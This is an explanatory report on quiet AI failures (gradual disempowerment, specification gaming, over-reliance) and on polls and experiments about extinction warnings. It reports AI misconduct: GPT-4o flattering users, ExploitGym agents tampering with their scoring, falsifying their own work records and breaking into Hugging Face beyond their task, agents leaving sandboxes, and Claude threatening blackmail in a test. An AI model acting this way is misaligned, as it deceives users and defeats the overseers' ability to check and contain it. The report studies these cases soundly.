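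The public alarm of September 2026 was the kind of reaction Jedlička has in mind, although the people who took part feared superintelligence rather than a slow loss of influence. If alarm about rogue machines slows automation generally, it could protect people from gradual disempowerment even if few of them have heard of that risk. Jedlička also warns that expectations can cause harm themselves, as when customers wrongly believe a bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money.

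His criticism makes the smooth decline in these scenarios less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work when an employer needs the strikers. According to Kulveit's theory, people lose that leverage early, so opposition would have to come before AI had replaced most of them.

### Whether some people would keep control

The most damaging objection to Kulveit's theory is that somebody would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would keep owning companies and other capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages too, competition among such easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever remained. Owners would continue to influence culture by paying for what they liked.

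The objection is strongest for the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries that host them. If their AI systems were truthful, these people could ask whether they were about to lose power, and they would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. Most of humanity might still lose its influence, but to other people. The post's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers didn't intend.

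Defenders of the theory replied that ownership on paper can become a formality. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant pointed out that when English kings lost their power, one was executed and another deposed, which looked more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The comparison still shows that a title can outlast the power that once went with it, but it gives no reason to think that powerful people would fail to notice the loss.

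A second reply is that owners keep their property only while a state enforces their rights. A person who can still work has something to fall back on if their savings disappear, unlike someone who lives entirely on investments or a pension. In an economy without wages, no one would have that fallback.

The deeper disagreement is about competition. In one scenario, two rival groups both use AI. Group A tells its systems to gain as much power as possible. Group B tells its systems to do the same, but only if the group's people stay in charge. If that condition slows B down even slightly each week, A eventually wins, and no human is in charge of A. Critics answer that with reliable AI the condition barely handicaps B, since its systems can compete just as hard and set aside a small share of the proceeds to look after people. One critic put the present cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of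 the world economy.

B may recover from falling behind if one round of research can make its systems trustworthy, but it will fall further behind with every new generation of AI if each one needs more checking. Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to keep increasingly capable systems reliable.

Legal protection runs into a similar difficulty. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, considers the worry that such companies would speed up disempowerment. It answers that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that they can tax the proceeds to support people who lose their jobs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that protection of this kind lasts only under a condition:

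AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share of resources people need

As an AI's dependence on people falls towards zero, so does its gain from trading with them, and only the losses it would suffer in a conflict still protect them. Economic growth doesn't solve the problem, since an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to give them even a small share of a very large economy. It could also outbid them for land, energy and materials. But the model assumes that the AI wants those resources and doesn't care about people, which is the misalignment that the objection rules out. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that assumption will hold.

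The objection refutes the claim that every human would lose power even if AI systems served their owners faithfully. But everyone who owns little would still face a bleak prospect, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary market competition could cause this without anyone plotting to seize power.

### How a score parts from its purpose

Engineers train AI systems on a proxy, a score that usually rises when the system does what they want. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Early in training, higher scores mostly mean better answers. Later the model may find answers that raise the score without being better, and the process reinforces them just as strongly.

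On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

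An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 from users, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6, even though the answers and their individual scores are the same.

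OpenAI then relied on similar measures to decide whether to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the positive results. The trial users' approval was poor evidence because training had made the model better at winning approval. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

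The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment testing whether the flattery disappeared without the thumbs-up reward. The episode is still good evidence that specification gaming can get past a leading company's checks and into a product that hundreds of millions of people use, but it cannot show how often that happens. Users noticed the flattery because it was so crude, and a model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in service.

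By 2026 the systems under test were often agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and they had more ways to cheat. That July OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and bring back a secret code as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, reports that the agents soon worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without breaking into anything.

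Agents at other companies have cheated too, so the problem is not limited to one laboratory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents left their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, to cheat on tasks. METR had recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These incidents don't establish a failure rate, which would also require knowing how many tasks the agents had completed honestly and how carefully anyone had looked for cheating.

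### The break-in at Hugging Face

About 700 of the ExploitGym agents went beyond producing the codes and took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which many accounts presented as an escape. The website *The Hugging Face Incident* says that 1,200 agents "broke out and started coordinating", and that three considered warning humans but none did. The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test.

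METR's later investigation found a stranger motive. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Around 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They already had a method for producing the right codes, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scoring system would read the records of their work and reject any code that an agent had obtained in the wrong way.

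Hundreds of agents therefore worked together to fool or tamper with the scoring system. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says in a summary of the same name that this was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computing resources to share. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put the check into operation, so the agents could have submitted their codes on the first evening and passed.

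The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, according to Greenblatt. They did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, but the intended target was the scoring system. More than 7% of the records in the investigators' collection contained false entries, and all the false entries the team found were small tests and easy to notice.

These conclusions about motive are provisional. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR took no payment for the work. The evidence of motive comes from reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The investigators collected records only from agents that had used the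 message board, and OpenAI had launched many times that number, so the fact that 700 of 1,200 agents joined in does not mean that 58% of AI agents would attack a company.

The break-in can be described as specification gaming, but it was also a case of machines going rogue. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some took part even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The two descriptions suggest different remedies. People who see the break-in as an escape will want AI systems contained more securely. Those who look at what the agents were trying to achieve will also want to know why OpenAI set impossible tasks, and why its training had produced agents that would go to such lengths for a passing score. Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, which suggests a third remedy, holding the company responsible.

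### Trusting a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to prefer a machine's suggestion to other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as with the false chatbot report about a Chinese ship's cargo, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. This can happen even with a good machine, because the more reliable it is, the less practice people get at catching its mistakes and the less prepared they are when it makes one.

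Medicine provides some of the best measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a tool after they had become used to it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the tool arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%.

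If the patients were similar, that is about 60 fewer people with a detected adenoma per thousand examinations. The true fall probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so some of the fall could be due to the season or to a change in the kind of patient who had an unassisted examination. The study also measured a loss of skill rather than automation bias, since the machine was off when the doctors missed the growths. The two are closely related, because doctors who pay less attention when they have a machine to rely on are less able to notice when it is wrong.

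The review's search found no other direct evidence of such a decline, and some results suggest the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who had trained without it, though the study looked back at only six doctors. AI might teach beginners where to look and still make experienced doctors less watchful. According to the introduction to a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, randomised trials gave promising results, but recent studies in ordinary clinics have cast doubt on whether these tools help doctors find more growths at all. If the benefit is small, even a modest loss of skill could cancel it.

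Courts have seen a cruder form of over-reliance. In 2023 lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts in several countries have since caught many others citing cases invented by AI.

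Court filings that cite cases invented by chatbots show that even professionals with a duty to check their sources sometimes don't. But these filings are a poor guide to how common over-reliance is, because an invented case is unusually easy to catch. The other side looks it up and finds nothing. If a chatbot cites a real case but slightly misstates the ruling, the error may pass unnoticed. There is also no count of the lawyers who use chatbots and check everything, so even a complete list of invented citations would not give a rate.

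When an institution trusts a machine too much, the damage can be far greater. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a program much simpler than modern AI to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and honestly claimed benefits, would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government could then demand repayment, and the person had to prove the program wrong.

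In 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way. In 2020 it announced it would refund about A$721 million for some 470,000 debts. Blind trust was only one cause, since government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, and ministers wanted the savings. Robodebt shows how many people one faulty rule can harm once an agency stops checking individual cases. It is little evidence of how many agencies make the same mistake, because a scheme that wrongs a few hundred people may never lead to a public inquiry.

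### How quiet failures can lead to a rogue machine

The specification gaming at Hugging Face is more like the control problem Price describes than a film villain's revolt. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and an outside company's computers seemed to hold useful clues. More capable agents with a more valuable target could do far more harm for similar reasons.

Over-reliance makes such behaviour harder to stop. Companies increasingly use AI to watch other AI, because no human team could read everything that thousands of agents produce. METR's investigators, for example, had to delegate their analysis of misbehaving agents to other agents that they did not fully trust. If people also lose skills through lack of practice, as the Polish doctors may have, fewer will be able to tell when a monitoring system has missed something, or to take over when it fails.

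Gradual disempowerment could remove a more basic obstacle to an AI takeover. Richards and colleagues expected a hostile AI's need for human labour to hold it back. If companies had already automated mines, power stations and chip factories to cut costs, they would have unintentionally removed that protection.

One of these failures can also lead to another without any machine going rogue. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future, which it treats as less likely than an AI takeover, in which companies sell assistants that flatter and manipulate people more and more subtly. Customers come to prefer assistants that play down the risks, and they hand over more and more decisions. The GPT-4o update was a clumsy version of such an assistant, and OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns the update raised. In this future, specification gaming produces flattery,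 which encourages people to over-rely on the assistants and so lose influence.

Some precautions would help against both the quiet failures and a rogue machine. Better scoring would have made the flattering update less likely and given the ExploitGym agents less reason to cheat, and people who keep their skills can catch accidental errors as well as sabotage. Other precautions are useful only against a machine that resists. A reliable off switch might stop a runaway agent, but it would not have helped the Australians with false debts, because their government could have switched the program off at any time but chose to keep it running.

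## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether extinction warnings lower concern about present harms.

### What participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, began their first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, on 1 February 2024. They ran a second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and a third with 4,800 Americans in June. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers balanced each sample by gender and political leaning and let nobody take part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance so they couldn't choose predictions to fit the results.

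Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Participants found ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses the most pressing immediate risks. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, and they came to think it confused how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome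 was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They asked all three questions in the third.

### Effects of the extinction headlines

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to do so within ten years. The article shows these gaps in a chart but doesn't give figures. Participants rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since extinction would be a greater harm than job loss. Some may have given lower impact ratings to outcomes they didn't expect to happen.

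The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, so the last column corrects for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | P-value | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
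| Existential risks: capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
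| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had evidently absorbed them. If people had a finite pool of worry about AI, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates for those risks rose, though only one increase remained statistically significant after the correction.

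The seventh estimate, from the second experiment, is the best evidence for the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the result narrowly missed significance after correction. A contrast effect could explain it, because a biased hiring decision may seem minor to someone who has just read about human extinction. But when a larger sample answered the same question in the third experiment, the ratings rose slightly. Each person in the second experiment had rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while each person in the third rated them all. Seeing every statement together may have weakened a real contrast effect, or the earlier result may have been chance.

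The coefficients and P-values from the third experiment imply 95% confidence intervals, on the ten-point scales, of roughly −0.1 to 0.4 for capability, −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood and −0.2 to 0.4 for impact. The headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of these ratings by much, though a fall of a tenth of a point would fit the data. People already rated immediate risks highly, but this does not help the critics, because high ratings leave little room for an increase and plenty for the fall that the distraction hypothesis predicts.

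The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* called the results "rather definitive" and said that reading about extinction had clearly raised concern about immediate risks. The first experiment supports the claim about immediate risks, but the third supports it only weakly. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

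Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, responded to the paper by admitting he had been wrong that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments measured, from competition between groups that lobby on AI policy. He thought fears about that competition had also proved unfounded, because campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, treats the effects on funding, regulation and the political agenda as open questions.

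### A small dose of warning

Five headlines add very little to what most participants had already heard about AI by February 2024, after the public debate of 2023. If that earlier coverage had already lowered their concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the drop. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a little more extinction news on people who had already seen some.

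Longer exposure can have a bigger effect on views of extinction itself. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. These people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask about present harms, so their results can't show whether such a large shift reduces concern about them.

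Warnings more intensive than those in the 2024 experiments reached millions of people in September 2026. The experiments can't show how people respond to repeated warnings that their friends and politicians are also discussing.

Another weakness is that the comparison group read nothing. Reading any five stories about AI might remind people of the technology's dangers and raise every rating a little, which could hide a small displacement effect. Comparison with a group that read neutral stories about AI would have separated the two effects.

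The three questions also measured belief rather than worry or attention. During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell although worry about it did not. Someone who reads about rogue machines could likewise stop reading about biased algorithms while still believing they are common and harmful.

### Ninety-seven people and a longer text

In a study by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans with no background in computing read seven or eight pages of warnings between January and May 2026. The warnings came from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Participants answered questions before and after reading.

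Participants came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers, which bear on a present harm, barely changed. Their answers about work were about seven times more probable if there had been no change than if there had been one (a Bayes factor of about seven). These questions covered predictions and preferences, such as whether AI would match human doctors within 10 to 20 years, rather than worry about unemployment.

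The study also bears on Philip Ball's complaint that stories about rogue machines shift blame away from companies. Participants read short accounts of harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. The warnings did not noticeably change how much responsibility participants gave to developers, although the evidence for this was only moderate. The result for the AI system was inconclusive.

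The researchers compared these 97 people's answers before and after reading but had no control group, so they could not rule out that answering the questions twice changed some answers. The participants also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the questions about it were different the second time, so this finding is hard to interpret.

The other 718 participants read explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the software as an agent that thinks and decides, and others as a tool that people use. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. This result counts against the idea that describing software in human terms is enough to distort people's priorities, at least after one sitting. It also suggests that the content of a warning matters more.

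### The missing quiet failures

The immediate risks that Hoes and Gilardi name do not include gradual disempowerment, specification gaming or over-reliance, and none of them closely resembles specification gaming. Job losses come closest to gradual disempowerment, since lost work is an early step in Kulveit's theory. But someone can worry about being laid off without fearing that people will lose control of the state. Misinformation overlaps with over-reliance when people believe a chatbot's mistakes, but it also covers lies that people spread on purpose.

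The results may not carry over to the three quiet failures. Most people have heard that AI may take jobs or spread false stories, and may have settled opinions about both. They are less likely to have thought about specification gaming. Concern about an unfamiliar problem might be easier to displace, or already too low to fall further. Concern about specification gaming might also grow, because many warnings about rogue machines describe it when explaining how AI could cause extinction.

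Before the reading, Hou and colleagues asked whether people might become "overly reliant on AI systems for important decisions". Afterwards, they replaced that question with others about losing control, including whether people would still be able to turn off advanced systems. Asking the original question again would have given at least a rough test of whether extinction warnings affect concern about over-reliance.

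### Making people choose

Participants can rate every risk highly, so their ratings may not show which one they think a government should deal with first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between rating and ranking. In a 2022 survey, 62.7% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When 251 other Americans ranked that goal among eight in March 2024, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only better transport and fewer car crashes.

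They also tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should come first. Half of them had already answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million. Answering the city question first lowered the typical threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. All the participants then rated whether they preferred spending on extinction risks or current problems, from −3 (strongly favouring the current problem) to +3 (strongly favouring the extinction risk). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

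In another experiment, 568 people faced similar choices, some after 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The averages were nearly the same with the training (−0.69) and without it (−0.68). The participants may have had fixed priorities, or they may not have known how to apply the training to extinction.

Both experiments suggest that people's spending priorities are hard to change, so a few headlines are less likely to overturn them. But neither experiment gave people a warning that might cause crowding out. In fact, the training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. Both studies also covered extinction from any cause and compared it with problems such as homelessness, so they can't show whether someone would take money from work on biased algorithms to prevent an AI takeover.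 The untreated groups in the two experiments differed by more than a point on similar scales, so one such survey is a poor guide to how much people value preventing extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first two experiments to rank risks by impact, and those in the second to rank them by likelihood as well. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI, recorded who signed it, and asked about AI policies and the importance of other social issues. The article lists these measures among its 19 outcomes but reports effects only for capability, likelihood and impact. The rankings would test displacement better than separate ratings because participants had to choose between risks. The data are in a public archive at Harvard.

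A problem that few specialists consider catastrophic can still rank fairly high when people have to choose their top concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, placed over-reliance and unsafe use 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts each picked the three that concerned them most. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

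### Whether present harms displace extinction

Conversely, people who read about biased or unreliable AI might become less worried about extinction, either because the immediate problem seems more urgent or because a machine that invents court cases doesn't seem capable of taking over the world. They might instead become more worried because they learn that companies release systems they don't fully control.

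Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could test whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about extinction, since the people who read about those harms also rated existential risks. Their article gives no estimate of the effect. A commenter on *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* pointed out that the published finding covers only one direction and that the opposite effect needs its own test. The post itself argues that the opposite effect has occurred in Washington, where hostility to AI ethics had made even the word "safety" unwelcome to the administration, which made officials slower to listen to arguments about extinction. That is an observation about politics, not evidence that individuals lose interest in extinction when they read about bias.

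### A more decisive experiment

A better test would deliver the warnings over a longer period, such as through a short daily newsletter sent for a month. Researchers could randomly assign participants to five groups. One would read about rogue machines, another about fraud and biased decisions, and a third about over-reliance, specification gaming and gradual disempowerment. A fourth would read neutral stories about AI, and a fifth would read about something else. The first two groups would test whether reading about rogue machines reduces concern about present harms, and whether the reverse also happens. The last two would show how much of any change came from reading about AI at all. Researchers could ask the same questions before the month, at the end and some weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

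The questions should describe each quiet failure through an example, such as doctors who stop checking a computer's advice, because few people know the technical names. They should also test whether people think of these failures unprompted, since someone whose attention had shifted to rogue machines might no longer think of over-reliance but still rate it as serious when asked. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) offers a way to measure this. Its survey used 24 scenarios covering 12 ways in which a generative AI tool can fail. Some participants learned how the tool had failed, while others learned only what it was for and had to think of a failure and its consequences themselves.

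Participants would also divide a budget. The options should include problems unrelated to AI, so that money for preventing extinction would not have to come from another AI problem. The researchers could measure attention by showing participants a page of headlines and recording which ones they opened. They could also let participants donate part of their payment, since people don't always act on the preferences they state. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that political messages about AI's economic effects changed policy preferences but made people less willing to take political action.

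Such a study would need a large sample. The intervals from the third Zurich experiment extend about a quarter of a point on either side of the estimate, and halving that margin would require roughly four times as many people in each group.

A newsletter experiment would still leave out the people who set the political agenda. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes an experiment that could be adapted for them, in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy and measured their responses. A new version could send half the offices a briefing on extinction and the other half a briefing on an unrelated subject. A week later, every office would receive the same invitation to a meeting about biased or over-trusted AI in public services. If the offices sent the extinction briefing accepted less often,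 that would be direct evidence of crowding out among legislators.

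## What opinion polls show people fear

Rogue AI became a leading news story after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Pollsters questioned Americans before and after, so their results offer a test of the distraction hypothesis. If fear of rogue machines crowds out other worries, fewer people should have worried about lost jobs, misuse or AI in daily life that autumn than in the spring and summer.

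Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern is growing in Britain too.

### Fear for human survival

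In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people, reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), about two-thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, while 22% put the risk at very small or nil.

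A person can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a disaster with a 1% chance of happening, so these answers don't show that two-thirds of Americans expect extinction. The phrase "could potentially" also makes it easy to agree. "Moderate" has no number attached, so one respondent may have meant 5% and another 40%.

These questions also don't specify a machine that acts on its own, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague could be counted among the worried in both polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, came closer to the rogue-machine scenario. It reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they were also concerned that AI might take jobs.

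Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, and 52% picked "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Misuse led by 19 points even though rogue agents were in the headlines. Quinnipiac did not report this question in its March poll, so we can't tell whether that lead had shrunk since the spring.

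The answers show that many people hold both worries. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 52% were more concerned about misuse, at least 25% must have feared for human survival but still been more concerned about misuse.

### Jobs and daily life before and after September

Three polling series include a reading from before the surge and another from after it.

| Question | Before | After | Source |
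|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Quinnipiac University |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | Reuters |
| Very concerned that people who want to work can't find jobs | 44% (July) | 48% (28 September to 4 October) | Pew Research Center |

The March figure on daily life comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. It asked whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good", wording that Quinnipiac University (2026) prints with past results. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin on the change between them is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from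 a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. Concern about daily life might have slipped a little, but it did not collapse.

The share of people who expected more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. At that pace it would have reached about 61% by September, eight points above the actual result. A critic could suggest that warnings about extinction explain the gap, but two readings are a poor basis for a forecast. The share with no opinion had also fallen from 18% to 11% by March, which left fewer undecided people to win over.

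The question is also an imperfect measure of present harms. Someone who believes AI agents may soon take over the internet could reasonably expect them to make daily life worse too. Fear of rogue machines might therefore have kept the figure from falling even as worry about unsafe advice or biased decisions declined.

The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series could be due to chance, since each poll has a margin of error of about three points. Still, the rise took the series to its highest reading since it began in March, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall.

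Pew's result is the firmest of the three because Pew questioned 5,062 people, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Brown and Rothschild (2026) noted in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that the 48% reading on the jobs question was the highest since Pew began asking it. Half the respondents also said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. But the jobs question did not mention AI, and concern had been climbing for years, from 27% in July 2022. Hiring was weak in autumn 2026 although layoffs were historically low, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with technology. Still, the result shows that people could become more worried about unemployment in the same weeks that they were hearing about extinction.

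Worry about AI's effect on jobs was growing before Coxon resigned. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, and the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. In Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), which Gallup published a week after the resignation, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) also found that attitudes to AI had worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. High concern about jobs that autumn therefore does not prove that the extinction warnings had increased it.

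Fear of AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's annual study of American fears, released on 20 October. AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. Chapman collected its data in the spring, before the September warnings, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Its results therefore belong with the polls from before the surge.

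### Data centres and distrust of the companies

Natasha Lennard suspected that warnings of extinction would help the industry just as Americans were uniting against data centres. Opinion on data centres is therefore a fair test of her argument. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community, and most opponents cited electricity costs and water use. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. According to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 66% opposed building new data centres, and opposition was even stronger to building them in respondents' own communities.

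The pollsters used different methods and wording, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. Still, people were plainly worried about data centres even after a month of warnings about rogue AI. The October poll also found that some 65% feared significant job losses and 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems. It is hard to tell whether the hacking figure reflects fear of rogue AI or of human misuse, since OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company and criminals can use AI to do the same.

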